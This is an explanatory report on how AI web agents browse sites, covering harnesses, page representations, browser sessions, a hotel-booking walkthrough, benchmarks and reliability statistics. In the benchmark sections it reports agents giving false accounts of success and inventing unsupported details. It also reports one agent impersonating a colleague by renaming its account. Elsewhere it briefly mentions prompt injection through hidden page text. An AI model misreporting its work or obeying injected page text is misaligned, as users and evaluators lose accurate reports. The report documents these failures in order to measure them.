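# How AI agents complete multi-step tasks on websites: reliability, permissions and security

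## How an agent works through a website

A web agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that pursues a user's goal by reading web pages and acting on them in a browser. It clicks, types, scrolls and follows links much as a person does. Many online services can only be used through web pages made for people, and an agent can use these pages even if the site's owner did nothing to prepare for it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists typical uses: comparing products, ordering food, reserving a table, booking travel and fetching receipts.

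Software has operated browsers for years without language models. A conventional automation script repeats steps that a programmer wrote for a particular page, such as clicking an element with a certain name, typing set text or waiting two seconds. If the site's owner moves the button, the script fails. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts traditional bots, which often follow predefined routines, with web agents, which read the current page and choose their next step based on its content.

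A search assistant also reads the web, but it only retrieves and summarises information. It can find which hotels in a town allow free cancellation, but it cannot book a room. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends plain web search over a browser for public information that needs no interaction. A model can also act through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or actions from another. The model then doesn't need to use the web page, but the service must have published an API and granted access to it.

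Products mix these methods. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job directly, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Two standards could make such direct access more common. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server offer tools that AI models can call. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that would let pages declare their functions to an agent (Google, 2026).

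### The loop

The model operates the browser only through a harness, the software that shows it the page, carries out its actions and sets its limits. A run begins when the harness sends the model the user's goal, a list of available actions and an observation, which is a representation of the current page. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. The harness performs the action and sends back a new observation, which the model uses to choose its next action. The run stops when the model returns a final answer instead of an action, when it needs something from the user, or when it reaches a limit. OpenAI's sample program, for example, stops after 20 model responses.

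*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes in detail one such loop, used by an agent that placed second in a contest for finding checkable answers on live websites. At each step the model received the task, the rules, a text record of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and, where relevant, a one-sentence note about the previous action. The average step used about 10,600 tokens (fragments of words or images) of input and produced 127 tokens of output.

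An agent can lose information it read earlier in a long run. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a harness that caps the input at 26,000 tokens. When a run exceeds the cap, the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. The agent would then lose a cancellation deadline it read early in a booking unless the summary included it.

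Han divides each turn of the loop into four stages, in which the harness parses the model's reply, executes the action, reports what happened and shows the model what it needs next. A failure at any stage can look like bad reasoning by the model. In one case, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the harness reported no detectable change, so the model abandoned it. Han used the same model in four official submissions and raised the score from 31 to 57 out of 100 by changing the harness. Each submission bundled several changes and had a single run on live sites, so nobody can say how much any one fix contributed. Still, the gain was large for an unchanged model, which means that a web agent's score reflects both the model and its harness.

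### What the model receives

A harness can present a page in several forms. The most obvious is a screenshot. Another is the page source, which is the HTML code the browser uses to build the page, or the DOM, the structured version of that code the browser holds in memory. The third common form is the accessibility tree, the browser's text outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows all three forms for one wiki page. A link that takes up several tags and attributes in the HTML is one line in the accessibility tree, with a number, the word "link", the label "Home" and a note that it is clickable. In the screenshot, the link appears as a few coloured letters.

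Screenshots work almost everywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents on computers and phones, uses them by default because not every application exposes clean structured information about its interface. But a screenshot covers only what is on screen. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent relying on vision may have to scroll and look again before it can choose a button further down, whereas a text-based agent may already have that button in its input. Browsers also draw certain dropdown menus outside the page, so a screenshot of the page omits the open menu. Han's agent once clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. Some charts show values only when the mouse rests on them, so the agent has to hover there before a screenshot can capture them.

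Page source has the opposite problem, since it can contain text that a person would not see or would barely notice because it is hidden, off screen or visually played down. Hidden text is one way to carry out prompt injection, in which the agent treats words on a page as instructions even though its user did not give them. The source also does not always match what the page displays. Han found sites that store digits as rarely used characters, which only the site's own font draws as numbers. On one site, this affected 3.5% of a line of text, including the whole figure that the task asked for.

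The accessibility tree is compact and identifies the parts of a page that an agent can use, but it leaves out layout and styling. Its quality depends on how well the site's developers labelled things and on how the harness trims it. *Region4Web* (2026) examines BrowserGym, a widely used research toolkit that removes elements with no properties of their own. Some of these elements group related items, and removing them turns the groups into one flat list. On a hotel page, this could leave three identical "Select" buttons with nothing to link each to its room and rate. Images and links can also lack names, so *Region4Web* uses the image's file address or the link's destination instead.

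Many systems therefore combine forms of input. The agents in *ANGLER* (2026), a security benchmark, receive the accessibility tree and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. The same software can print each element's number onto the screenshot, a technique called set-of-marks. Anthropic's browser extension also uses both text and images. The company's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists one permission for reading text on pages and another for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. Han plans to add a list of elements to the screenshots but wants to test it first, citing earlier work in which such hybrids did not always help.

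### How the model acts

An agent that works from screenshots usually gives the coordinates of a point on the screen, and the harness clicks there. OpenAI's integration guide lists every action its computer tool supports: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, keypress, drag, move and screenshot. These cover nearly everything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. The process is most likely to fail when coordinates in the screenshot are converted to coordinates on the real screen.

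In Han's first version, the harness captured the screen at 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the model's API shrank the image to about 1440 by 810 before the model received it. The harness applied the model's coordinates to the full-size screen without scaling them, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. Multiplying the coordinates by 4/3 (1920/1440) corrects this, so a click that the model places at (284, 396) moves to (379, 528). The version with this correction solved 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8. It also included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinates. The model had been accurate to within a few pixels all along. Newer models are more accurate still. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating interface elements in screenshots, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scores 92.7%, against 76.9% for the company's previous model.

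When the harness numbers a page's buttons and fields, the model doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click. It replies with a command such as "click 14" or "type in 9", followed by the text. Numbering also prevents a common mistake of text-based agents, inventing a selector (the technical address of an element) for something that does not exist. However, the agent cannot reach elements that are left out of the numbering. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* filters its list to elements that are visible, addressable and clickable, and a seat map or calendar drawn as a single image may have no separate elements to number.

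Code is the most flexible option. The model writes a short script, and the harness runs it in the browser. One script can fill in six fields, loop through a list of rooms or take a different path if a message appears. OpenAI recommends this method for GPT-6 Astra and keeps the mouse-and-keyboard tool as an alternative. The risk is that a script can take several actions before the model looks at the page again, so in its sample instructions OpenAI tells the model to inspect a screenshot before acting and to check the screen after a short group of actions.

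### Sessions, origins and whose browser it is

When a person signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. For as long as it lasts, the cookie marks those requests as coming from someone who has already signed in. This logged-in state is called a session. According to Notebookcheck, such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. An agent in a browser with a live session can therefore act as the user without handling a credential.

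Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host and port that a page comes from. A hotel's booking page and the payment company's card form embedded in it normally have different origins, so code on the hotel's page cannot read the card number. This barrier restricts website code, but by itself it does not stop a person from reading a figure on one site and typing it into another, or an agent from doing the same when it operates the browser in the person's place.

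An agent's access to websites therefore depends on which browser it uses. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's workplace agent, opens a hidden tab in the user's own Edge browser, where it has the user's cookies and sessions and the same access to sites as the user. The model can run on a different machine from the browser. In Chrome's auto browse, for example, the clicks happen on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud (9to5Google, 2026).

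A remote browser runs on the provider's computers. ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and sessions, has no access to the user's open tabs or saved passwords, and keeps working after the user closes the laptop. However, the user has to sign in again to each site that requires an account, and a site may block the remote browser even though it works normally in the user's own. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a middle option, a separate browser inside the desktop app, into which users can copy their logins site by site. The app leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chooses to include them.

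The main products in late 2026 cover all these arrangements. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes between the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the browser inside the desktop app, and the extension for the user's own Chrome. OpenAI has retired its earlier standalone browser, according to *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. Google has auto browse in Gemini in Chrome, and its Gemini Spark agent can use either the local Chrome or a remote browser. Anthropic has the Claude in Chrome extension and the built-in browser in Claude Cowork, and Microsoft has Copilot Cowork.

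### Booking a hotel room

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room on a small hotel's website, which the agent has never encountered. The room must be refundable and available to two adults for three nights from 12 March, at no more than €600 in total. This is a state-changing task because it ends by changing something on the site, in this case by creating a reservation. To complete it, the agent needs information that only the user has, access to accounts or means of payment, and authority to take steps that bind the user.

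| Step | What the agent does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds the booking form; enters dates and guests | Information: dates, number of guests. Access: a site that admits the agent |
| Compare rates | Reads the cancellation terms of each rate | Information: whether a partial refund or a credit counts as refundable |
| Check the total | Adds taxes and fees; compares the sum with €600 | Information: whether the limit includes charges payable at the hotel |
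| Select a room | Picks a rate and continues | Nothing new; the agent can still go back |
| Enter guest details | Types names, email address and phone number | Information: the details. Authority: to share them with this hotel |
| Sign in, if required | Uses an account or creates one | Access: a session or login. Authority: to open an account |
| Enter payment | Fills in the card form | Access: a card. Authority: to use it here |
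| Submit | Accepts the terms and presses the final button | Authority: to enter the contract and incur the charge |
| Verify | Checks dates, price and terms on the confirmation | Access: the confirmation page or email |

The early steps determine whether the agent books the right room, even though they look harmless. Three nights at €190 come to €570, which is within the limit, but a 10% tax shown only on the last page raises the total to €627. The site may say "refundable" beside the price, or it may put the refund condition behind a link or in a note that opens when the mouse rests on an icon, where a screenshot would miss it.

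Products check with the user at the later steps in the table. Google's auto browse aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a form, and may hand the browser to the user to create an account, accept terms of service or complete a payment. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for approval in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, but by then the hotel may already have the guest's name and phone number.

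The page can also change while the user is deciding whether to approve an action. One of OpenAI's code samples, written for a simple parcel-pickup page, checks the target again immediately before the click and refuses to proceed if the control has moved. A hotel agent would need to recheck the total and the cancellation terms in the same way. After the user approves and the form goes through, OpenAI's booking demo, which fills in a fictional reservation, compares the saved fields and the confirmation with the intended submission.

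## How often agents complete web tasks

The confirmation page in the hotel example shows that a reservation exists, but whether the agent completed the task depends on what the tester counts as completion. A success rate is the share of tasks that a stated judge counts as completed under stated criteria. Rates published in 2026 range from 1%, for a small open model on long tasks, to nearly 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone has scores as far apart as 33.5% and 92.8%.

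### What counts as completion

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. In some benchmarks, a program checks the site's database or shopping cart for the right record after the run. This requires access to the site's internal data, so these benchmarks mostly use copies of websites. Others compare the agent's final answer with a stored one, which works for a fixed fact, such as the year a hotel opened, but not for tonight's price, which changes. Others use a rubric that splits the task into separate requirements, such as the right dates and a refundable rate, and a person or a model marks each one. The most demanding tests measure whether the user could act on what the agent delivered, including whether the evidence supports it.

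These criteria can produce different results for the same run. Suppose the agent books the right room for the right three nights, but tax brings the price to €627, so the user is charged more than the €600 they authorised. The booking passes an end-state check that covers only the room and dates, but fails one that also covers the total. It passes a comparison with a stored answer if that answer is the name of the hotel. On a rubric of six equal items it earns five, or 83%, which is a good result if the tester averages the items but a failure if the tester requires all six.

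Now suppose the user wanted only a recommendation. The agent names a hotel that meets every condition, but adds that guests can cancel until 24 hours before arrival, a deadline that does not appear on the page it cites. A user who trusts this claim could lose the price of the room. The agent changed nothing on the site, so there is no end state to check, and the hotel's name matches the stored answer. A grader using a rubric would catch the invented deadline only if one of the rubric's items covers sources.

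### Programs, people and models as judges

WebArena, an older benchmark, uses programs to judge whether an agent completed a task. Its 812 tasks run on self-hosted sites that include a shop, a forum and a map, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a collection of published scores. A program applies the same rule every time, but it can fail a run that reached the goal in a way the programmer did not foresee. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an earlier comparison of human and rule-based judgments on a sample of WebArena runs. People passed 55.1% of the runs by an agent using Claude 3.7, while the benchmark's own rules passed 30.8%. The best WebArena score that Steel.dev lists is 74.3%, and some of the runs counted as failures may have reached the goal.

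Human review is the usual reference standard, but it is slow and expensive. *Web Bench*, a benchmark from Skyvern, which sells web agents, puts the cost of human evaluation at about $3,000 per agent.

Most testers use a language model as the judge. Xue and colleagues built one called WebJudge. The model first lists the key requirements of the task. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps only the relevant ones, because a long run can produce more than 100 screenshots. Finally, it judges whether the agent completed the task, using the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the record of actions. WebJudge does not use the agent's final message, because agents often describe things that did not happen.

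With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of runs. Its estimates of agents' success rates differed from people's by only 3.8 percentage points on average, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancelled out. The estimates also depend on the underlying model. People put the success rate of Operator, an early OpenAI web agent, at 61.3%. For the same runs, WebJudge's estimate was 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o.

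### Why the early scores misled

In 2024 and early 2025, developers mostly reported results on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboard* lists scores of 89.1% for the open-source agent Browser Use and 87% for Operator.

To test how much browsing WebVoyager tasks required, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. They also found that WebVoyager's automatic judge often accepted invented content in agents' final messages. The highest WebVoyager score has since risen to 99.19%, but Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* (2026) warns that scores depend heavily on which outdated tasks testers remove and which judge they use.

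Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Of the 650 tasks they sampled from an older collection to build it, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They kept or rewrote some of the rest and added new ones. A task is easy if a person needs up to five steps, medium at six to ten, and hard at eleven or more. The search-only agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

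At least two people judged every run in the 2025 study, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. Four other agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, including Browser Use, which had reported 89.1% on WebVoyager. Companies have long since replaced these agents, as well as those on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*. The leaderboard's team reproduced the results it lists, and the best score is 42.33%. It has no model newer than August 2025 because the team has paused updates.

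Online-Mind2Web excludes tasks on sites with strong bot protection, so every score on the benchmark mostly reflects how agents perform on sites that don't block them.

### Online-Mind2Web in 2026

In July 2026, outside human reviewers found that Navigator n1.5, an agent from the company Yutori, had a success rate of 97.3% on the 300 tasks. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) had first reported 94.5% from an internal evaluation. According to Yutori's *What's New* (2026), the 97.3% figure is based on three independent reviews, extra checks of borderline cases and a final check by the researchers behind the benchmark.

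The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University keeps separate Online Mind2Web leaderboards for human and automatic judging, and requires agents to start on the named website instead of a search engine. It has outsourced the human reviews to Careerflow, a data company that charges developers $3,500 to evaluate a full set of runs and donates part of the fee to the group. Kohli (2026) writes in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* that the company has no stake in the results.

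Hark's agent Handoff has the highest score on the human-judged board, 97.67%, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* also ranks Handoff first, although Hark is a competitor. Handoff completed 293 of the 300 tasks, only one more than the agent that scored 97.3%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems.

Browser Use, which sells web agents, reports a score of 97% for its cloud agent. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, its chief executive, Müller, describes having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revise the web agent in repeated cycles of testing and debugging. The biggest improvement came from letting the web agent write Python to read pages and extract data. The company kept all 300 tasks in the test and published its prompts, results and judgments.

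However, Browser Use supplied both the agent and the judge for this test, building the judge with Anthropic's software for building agents. Müller argues that a judge looking only at screenshots would think the agent had invented data that it had collected with code, which is a reasonable objection to WebJudge. Repeated tuning can also fit an agent to particular test tasks. Müller reports using separate training and validation tasks and spending much of the review time rejecting fixes that suited only one task. The human-judged results of Yutori and Hark make a score of 97% credible, but nobody has reviewed the Browser Use agent in the same way.

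OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 but, as Müller points out, did not publish the judge, the harness or the results for individual tasks. *Webwright*, a Microsoft Research project by Lu, Xu and colleagues, reports 86.7% for the same model, run in the project's own harness and scored by the benchmark's standard automatic judge. Steel.dev calls human evaluation the clearest basis for comparison and advises comparing automatic scores only when the tester publishes the judge, the run records and the task-level results.

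### Odysseys and longer tasks

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks take a person ten steps or fewer on one site. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests longer tasks. The team collected browsing histories from 248 volunteers and used a language model to combine related sessions into larger tasks. They also added tasks they wrote themselves and tasks that a model generated and people reviewed. The final 200 tasks run on live sites, and their instructions average 272 words. One asks for an online document that plans a trip to all 30 major league baseball stadiums, including a game at each, travel between them, places to stay and local food.

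Each task has about six rubric items. A language model from Google judges one item at a time, using the screenshots and the record of actions. On 120 runs that people also judged, this method's verdict on the whole task matched theirs 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the Online-Mind2Web judge. Jang and colleagues tested only other organisations' models and did not include an agent of their own.

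The best model in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied every rubric item on 44.5% of tasks, and its average rubric score was 68.9%. It fully completed 97.8% of easy tasks, 71.7% of medium ones and 11.0% of hard ones. More than half of the 200 tasks are hard, so the same agent would have had a very different overall completion rate on a different mix.

The testers' limit of 100 steps also lowered the score. When they allowed 200 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 76.5% of the tasks. A small open model, Qwen-3.5-9B, did no better on the hard tasks with the extra steps, which suggests that they help only an agent already making progress.

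Since a 100-step run took Opus 4.6 about half an hour, the researchers also measured efficiency. They divide the share of rubric items that the agent satisfied on each task by the number of steps it took, then average the results over all *N* tasks:

efficiency = (1/*N*) × Σ (*sᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the rubric score on task *i* and *nᵢ* is the number of steps. A perfect run contributes 2% if it takes 50 steps and 1% if it takes 100. GPT-5.4 had the best result, 1.15%, compared with 1.06% for Opus 4.6, even though it completed fewer tasks. A step means one call to the model, and GPT-5.4 requested about two actions per call while Opus requested one. An agent can therefore improve its result by grouping actions as well as by finding a shorter route. Nobody knows the minimum number of steps for each task, so the measure cannot show how far an agent is from the best possible run.

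The Odysseys project page still gives 44.5% as its main result, but Lu and colleagues have reported 60.1% with Webwright, a harness that lets GPT-5.4 write and run browser scripts from a command line. The same model scored 33.5% in the original test, where it worked mainly from screenshots. Both tests allowed 100 steps, but one Webwright step can contain a whole script, so the limits were not equivalent. Lu and colleagues were also testing their own harness, and they work for Microsoft, which sells web agents.

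### The newer Browser Use board

In *Best model for browser agents*, updated on 29 October 2026, Browser Use ranks models on 180 long tasks on live websites. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 81.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 79.4, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 76.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 75.0. Browser Use used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge but gives no figure for its agreement with people.

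The leading score is an average of weighted rubric scores, not a success rate, so a half-finished task still earns points. The two measures can differ widely. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 had an average rubric score of 68.9% but fully completed only 44.5% of tasks. Browser Use does not report how many of the 180 tasks GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed.

The company reports a score of 72.9 for its own agent, well below the leader's, but emphasises that its model costs are 11 cents per task, compared with $1.92 for the leader. GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 14.3 minutes per task. More computation did not always improve results. GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 79.4 at its "high" reasoning setting to 71.5 at "max", while the cost rose from $1.86 to $4.71.

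### EverydayBench and usable results

*EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) sets a stricter standard, with 77 tasks that people might give an assistant, such as choosing a product, planning a trip or preparing a research table. The agent can choose its own sources and methods, and the tasks have no single correct answer. Most of the team work at universities, with others at Google Research and the company flowith AI.

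One task asks the agent to find one to three studio flats to rent. A program recalculates the monthly and move-in costs and compares them with the user's limits. A language model then opens the property pages the agent cited and checks the rents and availability dates. Taking these findings into account, the model scores each part of the result from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. An unsupported claim lowers the score but does not automatically fail the task.

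To pass, a task needs an overall score of at least 85%, and no part may score below 3. If the hotel task had six equally weighted parts, a booking over budget might score 5 on five of them and 1 on price. Its total would be 26 out of 30, or 87%, but it would fail because the price score is below 3. A good recommendation with one unsupported detail might lose a single point and pass with 97%. Several small faults can also cause a failure, since a result that scores 4 on every part gets only 80%.

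Huang and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and usually a reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra followed with 49.35% each. Of all 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed. The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 12.99% in Qwen Code.

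The pass mark affects the figures even more. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass 85.7% of tasks with an overall pass mark of 75%, and 11.7% with a pass mark of 95%. The ranking of the configurations changes much less, so the benchmark is better evidence of which agents are stronger than of how often an agent is good enough.

| Cutoff for the overall score | Claude Opus 5.5 | Runs of the 19 main configurations |
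|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.7% pass | 53.9% pass |
| 80% | 75.3% | 44.1% |
| 85% (the published rule) | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| 90% | 33.8% | 18.4% |
| 95% | 11.7% | 7.4% |

In four high-scoring configurations, most deductions were minor, with 72% of the parts that lost marks scoring 4. The most common research fault was a claim that went beyond its source. For a bookstore that wanted to expand its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed a referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention. Agents also missed users' unstated needs. When asked to check the market for a holiday cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, GPT-6 Sol did not check whether local rules allowed short-term rentals.

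The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the two human markers about as much as they agreed with each other (0.628 versus 0.642, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers planted 472 errors in sourced claims, the judge caught 90.7% of them. It also flagged 11.7% of the claims they had left unchanged.

Scores fall when results are judged later. Huang and colleagues repeatedly judged the same set of results as the cited web pages changed. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices and availability had changed. New runs a month later showed no consistent decline, so the drop came from outdated results, not worse agents.

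EverydayBench has two limitations as a measure of browsing. The researchers repeated any run interrupted by a timeout or technical failure, but a user would experience the interruption as a failure. Many of the tasks also need little use of a browser. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% both with browser control and with search alone.

### How the same model can score 33% and 93%

GPT-5.4 appears in enough of these tests to show how much the conditions matter.

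| Test | Tasks | Who reported the result | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Mostly short, on live sites | OpenAI | 92.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | The same tasks | Lu and colleagues | 86.7% |
| Westworld | Purchases and travel bookings on simulated sites | Yutori | 86.0% |
| Navi-Bench v2 | Everyday consumer tasks | Yutori | 68.0% |
| Odysseys | Long, across several live sites | Lu and colleagues | 60.1% |
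| Odysseys | The same tasks | Jang and colleagues | 33.5% |

The two Odysseys rows differ mainly in the harness, but the gap between Online-Mind2Web and Odysseys reflects task length and the number of sites per task. An agent on a long task must meet more requirements and carry information from site to site. If the tester requires every item to be right, a run with one omission counts as a failure, even if the rest is correct.

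A developer can adapt an agent to the 15 sites in WebVoyager more easily than to the 136 in Online-Mind2Web. But benchmarks with more sites do not always produce lower scores. Navigator n1.5 scored 97.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 88.0% on Navi-Bench v2, which uses a smaller selection of shops, travel services and property sites. Yutori designed Navi-Bench v2 around results that a program can verify, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

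Most of these scores also come from tasks that mainly involve reading. Jang and colleagues designed Odysseys around browsing and comparison, and avoided tasks that require completing a purchase or submitting a form. Skyvern found that 2025 agents succeeded much less often at tasks that involved logging in, filling in forms or downloading files than at tasks that only required finding information. People checked the results, which covered 452 sites, but Skyvern's own agent came first on the harder tasks.

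Filling in forms may not be the main obstacle. Navigator n1.5 scored 93.0% on Westworld, where agents make purchases and bookings on simulated sites. ClawBench uses live sites for tasks such as purchases, appointments and job applications, and the best score Steel.dev lists for it is 33.3%, from an older model. The models and judges also differ, so the sites cannot explain the whole gap, but simulated sites do not reproduce every login, pop-up and bot check found on real ones. The scores near 97% are therefore good evidence that an agent can find a refundable room on a site that lets it in, but much weaker evidence that it can pay for the room.

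## Repeat runs, long tasks and false reports of success

A score such as 97% is an average over many tasks. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel every month needs to know whether it will do that one task correctly each time and whether it will report any failure. Both are part of reliability, while capability is what an agent can do at least once. An agent that books the right room in one attempt out of three is capable of the task but not reliable at it.

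In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning that failures do limited harm. They work at Princeton, where the team behind the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard now focuses on measuring reliability.

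Researchers summarise repeated runs with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent completes a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose a booking takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the booking. If the steps are independent, meaning a mistake at one does not change the odds at another, the chance of a correct booking is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step booking succeeds in about 61% of runs. At 99.9%, about 95% succeed.

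| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The same calculation applies to whole tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a booking will complete five in a row about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea to time, measured by how long a task would take a person. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, the success rate halves at a fixed interval:

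success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one eight-hour workday has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It can reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. The essay offers the constant failure rate as a baseline for comparison with real agents, and describes the evidence for it as merely suggestive.

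### When errors are not independent

An agent can often correct a mistake. If it picks the wrong date and notices before submitting the form, it loses only a few steps. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects half of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5%, which raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 61% to 78%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared success on long tasks with the simple model's predictions. It tested 19 AI models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, carried out through APIs instead of web pages. The AI models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-part chains, excluding chains that none of them passed. Success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than predicted from the subtask rates. Part of this gap arises because the grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones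 depend on, so an agent can pass without doing all 20 subtasks. The typical successful run made just 14 calls.

Other mistakes do more damage as a run goes on, because later steps rely on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their original errors. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

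Errors like this could make success fall faster on long tasks than the simple model predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports such a fall and attributes it to positive correlation between errors, but correlation alone would have the opposite effect. If the average error rate per step stays the same and the errors cluster in a few runs, more runs finish without any. For success to fall faster, the error rate has to rise during the run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independence between errors as a useful starting assumption. It concludes that real runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

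### Running the same task again

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser work. With GPT-5, their agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly two fifths of the tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed when given the same instruction.

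They also ran three models three times on each task. The last column below shows what the single-run rate would predict if every task were equally difficult and the runs were independent.

| Model | Average success in one run | Success in all three runs | Prediction for three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

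The actual results are much higher than the predictions because agents tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. The 59% figure therefore applies to a booking that has a 90% chance of success each time, but not to an agent that averages 90% across different bookings. In the extreme case, an agent might always succeed at nine hotels and always fail at a tenth, so trying again at the tenth would not help.

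Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words made two small models more consistent and a third less so. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the benchmark's checker required, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Allowing up to five retries with the original wording raised it to 55.7%, but those retries relied on the benchmark to report that a run had failed, which hotel websites don't do. For Kimi 2.5, retries helped more than clearer wording. In the hotel example, the user could remove one source of variation by stating at the start whether a credit counts as a refund.

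Web pages also cause variation between runs, for example through timeouts and slow loading. Two runs of a web agent can have almost the same overall success rate but different outcomes on many individual tasks, according to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026). On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus and Qwen both reached a best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not repeat it. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs.

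*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes five runs per task, and calls one pass in five runs "luck recorded as competence". Like EverydayBench, it does not count runs that broke down for technical reasons. Repeated failures can also come from errors in the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the checker rejected a valid result or because the task was broken.

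Requiring repeated success widens the differences between models. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the 19 models differed by at most seven points when one success in five runs was enough, but by up to 44 points when all five runs had to succeed. Even on questions that people find easy, the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, compared with 96% to 98% on a single try.

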